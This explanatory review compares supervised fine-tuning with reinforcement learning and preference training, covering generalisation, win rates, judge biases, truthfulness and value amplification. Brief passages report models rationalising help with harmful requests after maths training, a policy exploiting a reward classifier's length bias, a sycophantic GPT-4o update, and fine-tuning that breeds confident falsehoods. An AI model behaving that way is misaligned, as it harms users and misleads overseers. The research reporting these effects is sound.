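A model can keep its old abilities and still fail when the task it has just learned changes slightly. The best-known claim about this comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, January 2025), where "RL" means reinforcement learning. Later studies reproduced its main result but mostly gave different explanations for it.

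### The card game and the street routes

Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, a first round of SFT. They then continued training with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute. Programs checked the answers, so the PPO training was RLVR.

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions along real streets. It was trained to answer with compass directions such as "east", then tested on relative ones such as "left". Two other tests changed only the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

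| Task and change | Before | More reinforcement learning | More SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

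The rows with new directions count individual steps, and the others count whole tasks. Reinforcement learning raised all six scores and SFT lowered all six, though not every difference is reliable. The test in new cities has only 18 routes, so the drop under SFT amounts to one route. The gains on new card values were small and depended on repeated attempts with feedback from the checker. Reinforcement learning gained 0.48 points with one attempt per problem and 5.99 with ten.

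Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but these scores measure success on changed tasks, which a model can fail for reasons other than memorisation. In navigation, a route ends after two wrong tries, and routes usually begin with a turn. A model that kept answering "east" when the rules required "left" would therefore fail almost every step it reached, however well it understood the directions.

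Reinforcement learning also needed the first round of SFT. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker could not extract a formula, and every run failed. After too much SFT, the model overfitted to the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new one. The study therefore compares a lot of SFT with a little SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

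Other researchers have since reported similar results in other fields. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning worked better than SFT for legal translation, and it cites studies of document classification and medical questions in which reinforcement learning also generalised better. In the medical study, reinforcement learning led SFT by 8 points on unfamiliar data.

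### Changing the prompts and demonstrations

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (October 2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always used the commands up, down, left and right. The test prompts replaced these with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols and explained what each one meant. After SFT on answers alone, Qwen solved 98 percent of the puzzles with the usual commands and none with the new ones.

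The researchers then kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old commands. Qwen's success rate jumped to 93 percent. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed during training. The same explanation fits Llama in the card game, where it scored 68 percent under the old values, but not Qwen, which scored 1 percent.

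Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the data. They varied the prompts, using random words as Sokoban commands and several values for the face cards. They also replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table shows Qwen's success rates, with Sokoban columns for the usual commands, arbitrary symbols, and a larger grid with two boxes.

| Training | Sokoban, usual | Sokoban, symbols | Sokoban, harder | Cards, usual | Cards, 11 to 13 |
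|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 100% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

Varied prompts largely solved the problem of renamed commands but hardly helped on the original card test, where face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13. The same model succeeded about 70 percent of the time when face cards were worth 5 or 7, so it could apply a new rule but could not do the arithmetic with numbers above 10, which it had never seen in training. The original test changed both the rule and the difficulty, and only worked reasoning helped with the difficulty.

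These results show that SFT can generalise well, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They also report only one reinforcement learning setting per model and task, so it is unclear how much that method would gain from varied prompts. Llama probably did not learn ordinary Sokoban properly with reinforcement learning, since it reached only 43 percent, against 99 percent with SFT on worked reasoning. The researchers also chose the best checkpoints partly by their scores on the changed tasks, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would be in practice.

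Keeping the model close to its starting point was less effective than changing the data. A penalty on changes to the weights raised Llama's success rate with renamed Sokoban commands from zero to between 48 and 67 percent, but lowered its success rate with the usual commands from 92 to 77 percent.

### Matching the amount of data

GRPO trains on several answers to each problem, while SFT datasets often contain only one. To study how much this difference matters, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside maths, including science, planning and everyday reasoning. GRPO, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty, raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

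The answers for SFT came from the larger Qwen3-14B and the model just trained with GRPO. One dataset had a single correct answer per problem. Another had about 138,000 answers in total, the same number as the GRPO run.

| Source of the SFT answers | One answer per problem | About 138,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

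With the larger dataset, SFT on the GRPO-trained model's answers matched GRPO, and the mixture scored 0.6 points higher. That lead is about one standard error of the difference, and the researchers did not repeat any training runs, so it could easily be due to chance. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half rather than nine to one, and it scored 42.6 against 42.5 for GRPO.

Both strong SFT results depend on an earlier reinforcement learning run. The SFT model was trained on answers from a model that had already learned to generalise, and when it was trained on 138,000 answers from Qwen3-14B alone, it was 7 points behind. The experiment shows that training with the SFT loss can pass on this ability, but not that a developer could skip reinforcement learning and get the same result.

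Much of the improvement may also come from answer format. Three of the 12 benchmarks account for about 8 of the 10 points that GRPO gained. One of them is MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, on which the score rose from 9.2 to 45.7 percent. But the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 45.0 percent for the same model before any of this training, under Qwen's own test conditions. After SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1 percent. Guessing would score about 10 percent, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most of the model's responses.

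Excluding MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, GRPO averages 44.7 on the other ten benchmarks, and SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B averages 41.7. SFT on the best single-answer mixture, which takes 70 percent of its answers from the GRPO-trained model, averages 44.5. Most of SFT's apparent weakness with one answer per problem therefore comes from the two closely related tests excluded here. Giving a readable answer to an unfamiliar question is a useful skill, but a different one from reasoning well in a new subject.

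### The objective

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the objective could matter. In its model, a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose either algebra or trial and error solves the training problems, but the demonstrations use only algebra. Reinforcement learning rewards both strategies and preserves the policy's initial odds between them. SFT strengthens only algebra, so it fails on a new problem that requires trial and error. If the new problem requires a diagram instead, both methods can fail.

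The proof assumes fixed features, training problems that do not affect each other, and a tiny but nonzero KL penalty. With no penalty, as in many RLVR runs, the policy in this model keeps only the working strategies that had higher probability at the start, which removes part of reinforcement learning's advantage.

Experiments with two models show that reinforcement learning does not always generalise. Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a reasoning puzzle, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, while Gemma's fell.

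*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) attributes memorisation to the SFT objective, citing a further experiment by Chu and colleagues in which SFT failed on new card values even when the training data included mistakes and the checker's feedback. But those examples seem to have kept the single rule and the bare answers that Lin and colleagues later identified as the problem. Hou and colleagues' results are stronger evidence on the objective's role, because training with the SFT loss worked as well as GRPO once the model had the right answers to copy. The choice of objective still matters indirectly, since reinforcement learning produced those answers.

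### The source of the answers

The source of the answers has a large effect even when the loss and the number of answers stay the same. In Hou and colleagues' larger datasets, switching the source from Qwen3-14B to the GRPO-trained model added 7 points. When Cheng and colleagues ran SFT on maths answers from Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside maths, while Qwen got worse on only some. They suggest that Qwen did better because its teacher came from the same family. This agrees with the evidence that answers close to what a model would write itself cause less forgetting.

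Poor training data can also make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered its score from 44.1 to 38.4 percent. Training on Qwen3-32B's final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning that led to them, raised it to 48.3 percent, and including the full reasoning raised it to 63.3 percent. Even training on reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised it to 53.0 percent, so the model had learned something more general than facts about maths.

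Ren, Wang and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but it trained on answers from a stronger model and the two methods used different amounts of compute, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective either.

### Number, variety and length of training

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, training on a larger number of distinct answers helped even when the total amount of training stayed the same. For example, three passes over 39,600 correct answers gave worse results outside maths than one pass over the full 138,000. Hou and colleagues also used a language model to label the solution methods and found 138. One answer per problem from the GRPO-trained model covered 101 of these methods, and eight answers per problem covered 132.

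A model trained without rare methods used them successfully 40 times on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 times for a model trained with them. This shows that rare methods carry over to new subjects, but the counts do not measure how much those methods contribute to the overall score. The paper's theory does not settle this either, because its predictions depend on each method's share of the data and not on the size of the dataset.

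Ren, Wang and colleagues found that repetition can matter more than variety. With the number and size of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8 percent for one pass over 20,000. This probably differs from other findings because their examples contained long reasoning from a larger model, which is harder to learn in one pass than answers from a model closely related to the one being trained.

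Stopping early can therefore make SFT seem unable to generalise. In the same study, performance outside maths often fell at first, then rose above its starting level over eight passes through the data. Answers became very long during the dip and shorter as performance recovered. Cheng and colleagues trained for only one and a half passes, so some of the declines they saw with SFT might have disappeared with more training. Longer training does not always help, though. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, and an aggressive schedule of 16 passes eventually hurt the 14-billion-parameter model.

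### Negative examples

Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of wrong answers, which ordinary SFT cannot do, but generalisation does not seem to require this. Hou and colleagues' largest dataset contained about 98,600 wrong answers, which SFT trained the model to imitate along with the correct ones. Replacing some 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones barely changed the average score (43.4 instead of 43.7).

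Imitating wrong answers can be useful because most of their steps may be right. One language model judged the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 82 percent of sampled wrong answers, and another did so in 91 percent. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which training on incorrect reasoning improved results on unfamiliar problems. But penalties may have contributed to Hou and colleagues' result, since the GRPO-trained model that wrote the answers had learned from penalties.

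The source and content of the answers are the best supported of these possible causes. Reinforcement learning produces suitable answers automatically, whereas SFT needs someone to supply them, but the choice of method does not by itself determine how well a model generalises.

### Unfamiliar user requests

All the experiments above trained models on tasks with checkable answers. In RLHF, the reward model also has to generalise. If it wrongly scores answers to an unfamiliar kind of request, the policy can learn the wrong behaviour. A checker for the card game, by contrast, applies a new rule perfectly once someone has programmed it.

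The most direct comparison is the 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, cited earlier for finding that RLHF makes answers less varied. They found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to new inputs, especially when these differed more from the training data. The study tested only summarisation and instruction following, and its models are now old, so it is weak evidence about present-day assistants.

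For SFT alone, the FLAN experiments described earlier are good evidence that broad data help. Ren, Wang and colleagues provide more recent but indirect evidence, because they tested their maths-trained models on ordinary requests. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. They scored the AlpacaEval responses with a reward model.

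| Maths data used for SFT | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Final solutions from Qwen3-32B | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| The same solutions with full reasoning | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| Human-written solutions | 52.8% | −0.45 |

The full reasoning helped most on science questions, but the final solutions alone helped more on ordinary requests, perhaps because clear, well-organised answers carry over to chat. The comparison with GRPO had mixed results on these general tests, and it provides little evidence about RLHF because GRPO's reward came from a checker.

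Training on maths also changed how the models handled harmful requests. After SFT with full reasoning, 67.3 percent of responses contained excuses for helping, such as an educational purpose, compared with 31.0 percent after SFT on the final solutions and 6.3 percent before training. The models also gave harmful answers more often. A method can therefore generalise well to unfamiliar problems while making a model less safe.

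## Which method produces answers that people prefer

Many requests to a chat assistant, such as those for advice or a short story, have no correct answer that a program could check. Researchers compare training methods on such requests by asking a person or another language model which of two answers is better. Many recent papers instead use benchmark scores, which measure ability rather than preference.

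### How researchers calculate a win rate

In a blind pairwise comparison, the judge reads a prompt and two answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Researchers randomise the order of the answers or show each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer.

Ties make the win rate ambiguous. Suppose a judge prefers model A on 50 of 100 prompts, prefers model B on 14 and has no preference on 36. A's win rate is 50 percent if ties stay in the total, 68 percent if each tie counts as half a win, and 78 percent if ties are left out. Papers also combine repeated judgments differently. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares each pair twice and counts one win plus one tie as a win. It reports the majority view of its four model judges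 separately from that of its three human annotators, so readers can see whether the two groups disagree.

### InstructGPT's human ratings

Ouyang and colleagues compared all three methods on one base model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Hired labellers judged answers to prompts from customers whose requests had not appeared in the training data. They liked plain GPT-3's answers least. The versions instruction-tuned on FLAN or T0 did better, scoring about the same on a scale from 1 to 7 as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. SFT on the contractors' demonstrations produced higher scores than either instruction-tuned version, and InstructGPT, which was trained with PPO after SFT, did best.

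| Model | Training | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Instruction tuning on NLP datasets | 26.8% |
| FLAN | Instruction tuning on NLP datasets | 29.8% |
| SFT | Contractors' demonstrations | 50%, by definition |
| InstructGPT | SFT, then PPO | 73.4% |

The labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons and to carefully prompted GPT-3 in 71 percent. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

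InstructGPT's lead over the FLAN model comes from changes in both the data and the method. The SFT and FLAN models used the same loss, but SFT was trained on demonstrations of what customers ask for instead of NLP datasets, and labellers preferred it about 70 percent of the time. Adding a reward model and PPO then gave a win rate of 73 percent over SFT, so the change in data helped almost as much as RLHF.

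Comparing two models through a shared opponent gives only a rough estimate of how often one would beat the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the results in the table imply that InstructGPT should beat FLAN 87 percent of the time and T0 88 percent of the time. Both measured win rates are about 9 points lower, which is more than the stated margin of error of 4 points.

The choice of prompts favoured some methods. Most customers had written their requests for earlier InstructGPT models, which had undergone SFT on similar demonstrations, so the requests suited models trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues thought this probably put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and found much the same ranking, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse. FLAN and T0 were at a disadvantage because customers'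 requests were mostly open-ended, unlike the NLP tasks these models were trained on. The ranking could have been different on a test of classification tasks.

The labellers had not written the prompts, so they also had to guess what the customers wanted. The held-out labellers had similar preferences, but they too were contractors rather than customers.

### Further SFT and preference pairs in Olmo 3

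*InstructGPT* did not test whether more SFT could have matched PPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) ran a similar test with DPO, using benchmark scores rather than a judge. It started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already finished SFT. For each prompt, Qwen3-32B generated one answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated another. The larger model's answer was always treated as the preferred one, without a person or judge comparing the two.

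They then trained one copy of the model with SFT on the preferred answers and another with DPO on the pairs. The average score on ten benchmarks was 70.3 before this training, 64.5 after the extra SFT and 72.9 after DPO. The extra SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, including the score for following precise instructions, which fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

The developers suggest that the preferred answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason. But the developers did not filter its answers for correctness, although they had filtered part of the earlier SFT data this way.

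The idea of pairing a decent answer with a worse one comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that such pairs can improve a model even if the preferred answer is no better than what the model already writes. In a controlled test, DPO taught a 3-billion-parameter model to write more sections with bold headings, even though each training answer had too few such sections.

The size of the benefit seems to depend on which models write the answers. In several experiments in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), answers from a single pair of models raised average benchmark scores by less than 1 percent, and in another they lowered the average slightly. In one setting, using more pairs increased the gain from 0.55 to 1.45 percent.

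For open-ended requests, Olmo 3 reports win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The table shows the win rate, adjusted for answer length, and a score on safety benchmarks after each training stage.

| Model | AlpacaEval: SFT | DPO | RL | Safety: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
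| Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate of all four models by 7 to 28 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it for three of them. Most of the rewards in reinforcement learning came from programs that checked maths, code and instruction following, but a language model scored the answers to chat prompts. When the developers extended this stage for Think 32B from 750 to 2,300 steps, its win rate fell to 69.1 percent, the same as after SFT, while its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5 to 78.1 percent. Training on checked answers can therefore make a model more capable while making a judge less likely to prefer its chat answers.

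### Expert judgments of a curated dataset

Human judgments of recent models are harder to find. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, asked three senior scholars to judge how well answers followed a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. The scholars had led the framework's development and each written 50 of the 150 test prompts, so they were well qualified to apply it but not independent of the project.

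The study's three models all started from the same 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and went through SFT and then DPO on a large general dataset. The baseline used only this data. The second model also used about 2,800 expert-curated demonstrations, roughly 0.1 percent of its SFT data. The third used these demonstrations and about 5,400 curated preference pairs, nearly 3 percent of its DPO data.

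| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated demonstrations against baseline | 51.3% | 14.4% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Demonstrations and pairs against baseline | 45.8% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Demonstrations and pairs against demonstrations alone | 28.0% | 20.9% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The few curated demonstrations made a clear difference, but its size varied greatly with the prompts. On one scholar's prompts, the judges preferred the model with curated demonstrations by 80.0 to 6.7 percent. On another's, the split was 33.3 to 20.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

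The curated preference pairs added a small lead that could be due to chance. Even the baseline had a DPO stage, so this result doesn't show that DPO was useless. The study was also too small to tell whether the lead was real. With ties and failures left out, the third model won 57 percent of the judgments. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 57 percent would take about 290 prompts with a clear winner, but at most 112 of the 150 prompts had a majority verdict, and some of those verdicts were probably ties.

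### SFT, DPO and reward training from two starting points

A method's win rate also depends on the model it starts from. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, on prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue dataset. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every pair of answers in both orders. The researchers counted pairs with conflicting verdicts as ties and excluded them.

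DPO always treated GPT-5.1's answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. In direct reward training, a third language model scored the policy's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GRPO raised the average of the two scores. No human preferences were involved, despite the dataset's name. The table gives win rates against the original instruct model.

| Method | From the instruct model | After SFT |
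|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct reward training | 72.4% | 73.8% |

DPO brought no improvement on its own but did well after SFT, which fits the advice to finetune on the preferred answers first. It scored 3 points higher than SFT alone, but each figure is uncertain by about 3 points, so the lead may be due to chance. Direct reward training helped the original model but made the SFT model worse.

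For Gemma 3-4B, however, SFT alone won 50.1 percent of comparisons with the original model, and direct reward training after SFT won 75.9 percent. The same reward lowered one model's win rate by about 5 points and raised Gemma's by about 26. A ranking of methods based on one model may therefore not hold for another.

Wiliński and colleagues also derived a reward from the demonstrations. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's answers by eight properties, including length, topic and the two scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that were classified as demonstrations, and kept updating the classifier as the policy changed. After SFT on the same demonstrations, this method reached a win rate of 85.8 percent. With only 500 demonstrations and no SFT, it reached 64.6 percent, compared with 57.9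 percent for SFT.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) also used one set of demonstrations for both SFT and reinforcement learning. The reward measured how close a sampled answer was in meaning to the demonstration. On AlpacaEval, again with a language model as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 21.0 percent of comparisons after SFT, 26.3 percent after reinforcement learning, and 30.7 percent after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *RLSR* used a single SFT learning rate for all its models, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. Still, both studies suggest that SFT leaves some of the information in its demonstrations unused.

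### Length and other biases in judging

Judges often prefer longer answers, and not always because the extra text is useful. In Sencar and colleagues' study, the model trained on curated demonstrations averaged 340 words per answer, compared with 152 for the baseline. Difference in length correlated with the verdict at 0.36, so length could account for about 13 percent of the variation in verdicts. Part of this preference was legitimate, because the framework requires context and an account of scholarly disagreement, which take space. Length cannot explain the small lead from the preference pairs, because the two curated models wrote answers of nearly equal length.

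The difference in length may also have weakened the blinding. A scholar who noticed that one answer was usually longer and closer to the framework could have guessed which model wrote it. The researchers checked whether the scholars favoured the curated models on their own teams' prompts and found no consistent tendency to do so.

Preference data can contain the same bias toward longer answers and pass it on to the model. In a fifth of the pairs that the Olmo 3 developers collected, the preferred answer was longer by more than about 540 tokens. For the Instruct models, they limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data. The resulting model scored lower on maths benchmarks, where long working helps, but the developers almost always preferred its shorter answers in their own informal tests, so they kept the limit.

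Longer answers don't always raise the win rate. In one run, Wiliński and colleagues stopped updating the classifier, and the policy learned to exploit the classifier's bias toward long answers. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, but the win rate after this training was 58.1 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for SFT alone. The win rate could reveal the problem because the judge was separate from the reward.

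Language model judges can also share preferences with the models that label the training data. The Olmo 3 developers tried replacing their older preference data with pairs of answers written by newer models and judged by a newer GPT model. AlpacaEval rose from 35.2 to 47.5 percent, but the average of the eight other benchmarks fell from 58.1 to 56.4. The new data may have taught the model a style that language model judges like. It may also have improved chat answers in ways that the other benchmarks don't measure. Only human ratings could distinguish between these explanations.

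Which method comes out ahead also depends on the judge's instructions. *AD4EDU* (2026) tests models that describe lecture slides for blind students. DPO did not clearly beat SFT in direct comparisons. A judge that scored answers against a written rubric gave the DPO model 6.32 and the SFT model 5.37, but this result contradicted all the other measures in the study.

### Truthfulness and safety

Raters can reward only the qualities they notice. A rater who does not check the facts may prefer a fluent false answer to a hesitant true one, and training will then favour confident falsehoods. Users also preferred the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it agreed with them too much.

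Ouyang and colleagues partly separated helpfulness from truthfulness and harmlessness. They told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also measured truthfulness directly, on tasks such as summarising a text, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of these answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, according to human raters. The smallest InstructGPT, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

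Despite its 85 percent win rate, InstructGPT produced only about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, and it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. These comparisons are with GPT-3, so they combine the effects of SFT and RLHF.

SFT can also reduce truthfulness. When Wang and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on demonstrations from the Tülu dataset, its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.4 to 48.9 percent. The 32B version fell from 57.8 to 48.6 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B rose from 45.2 to 49.2 percent. Reinforcement learning with the same demonstrations mostly avoided the losses. These scores came from an automatic benchmark, not human raters. SFT may cause the losses by training a model to state facts as confidently as its demonstrations do, including facts the model has not learned.

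The Olmo 3 results show that safety and chat quality can move in opposite directions. DPO raised Instruct 32B's AlpacaEval win rate by 27.5 points but lowered its safety score by 3.2 points. The longer reinforcement learning run raised Think 32B's safety score from 68.8 to 83.6 but lowered its win rate by 5 points.

### Whose preferences a model learns

A win rate averages over judges, so it can hide that a model suits some people much better than others. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* using surveys instead of a judge. They chose multiple-choice questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, answered differently. They then built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

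They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. All stages, including GRPO, used data from these survey answers. They usually kept the earlier stages evenly balanced to isolate the effect of the final stage. They then measured how often each finished model agreed with one group rather than the other.

On questions covered in training, all five sequences amplified the imbalance in the data. If most of the training answers came from one group, the model gave that group's answers even more often than they appeared in the data. Training therefore departed from the theoretical optimum for SFT, which would only reproduce the proportions in the data. Counting only each model's most likely answer would exaggerate the imbalance, but the pattern also appeared in the full probabilities.

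Amplification was weakest when GRPO came last, especially after DPO. It was stronger after SFT alone or when DPO came last. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that GRPO's sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves little training signal. Letting the models reason before answering also reduced amplification, though they still leaned towards the group with more answers in the data.

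The same lack of signal can make an existing preference hard to remove. The researchers trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B with SFT to favour Democrats or Republicans to different degrees, then tried to correct them with further training. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every copy back to an even split. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and a strongly partisan model needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers. For some copies, no data mixture restored balance when the training sequence included GRPO, probably because the policy hardly ever sampled the opposing answer.

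Preferences can even spread through data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks on school maths, general knowledge and everyday reasoning, then finetuned smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models' answers to the survey questions shifted towards those of their teacher's group. Developers who use another model to write their demonstrations may therefore pass on its opinions to the model they train.

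## Why preference training might beat imitation

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT version. The SFT version was trained only on demonstrations, while InstructGPT was also trained on human comparisons, and this extra information alone could explain its lead. It is harder to explain why RLHF often beats DPO, which can learn from the same comparisons.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) present this as a puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. RLHF is online because the policy trains on its own new answers, whereas DPO is offline when it trains on a fixed set of pairs. No person judges the new answers in RLHF, so the reward model's only information about human preferences comes from the original comparisons. According to the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data cannot add information. Training with a reward model should therefore do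 no better than fitting the policy directly to the comparisons.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

A policy can serve as its own reward model if we treat the log-probability of an answer as its score. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that best fits the comparisons in this way, and $\hat r$ the best-fitting ordinary reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the two kinds of model can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, then

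$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] + H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The right-hand side is the result of reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus in place of the usual KL penalty.

The proof has two steps. First, both fits minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they give the same function, and $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$. Second, reinforcement learning maximises $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y)] + H(\pi)$, which equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$ and is highest when $\pi=\hat\pi$. For example, if 80 percent of raters prefer the full sentence about Paris to the single word, the reward gap is $\log 4$. Reinforcement learning on this reward gives odds of four to one for the full sentence, and fitting the policy directly gives the same odds.

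The theorem assumes that both methods use the same comparisons and every stage reaches its exact optimum. A second version covers DPO and a reference model, but it also assumes the policy can represent the best solutions. Neither version requires many comparisons or good coverage. If several functions fit the data equally well, the theorem shows that both methods have the same set of possible solutions, but two training runs may find different ones.

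The most important premise is that the reward model and the policy have matching sets of functions. This looks reasonable because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the last layer.

### Online training wins anyway

Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction by training Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both offline and online training, so a difference in algorithm could not affect the result. The offline version trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons selected the best and the worst, and DPO trained on those pairs. The policy generated all its summaries in one batch before training, so this was a limited form of online training.

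The online model's summaries, judged by GPT-4o, had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than the offline model's. After offline DPO, a round of online DPO improved the policy more than a second offline pass did.

The online round also improved a score that combines fit to the comparisons with closeness to the reference model. Offline DPO had made only one pass at a low learning rate ($3\times10^{-7}$), and the improvement suggests that it stopped short of the optimum. The premise of exact optimisation therefore probably failed as well.

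### The explanations they tested

Perhaps a policy learns more from its own answers. Swamy and colleagues object that these answers contain no new human judgements, and that one could in principle calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling. But even redundant answers could make a good policy easier to find in a limited number of updates. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in online training, which barely changed the win rate. This is a weak test, because a policy might benefit from seeing its own answers without needing more prompts.

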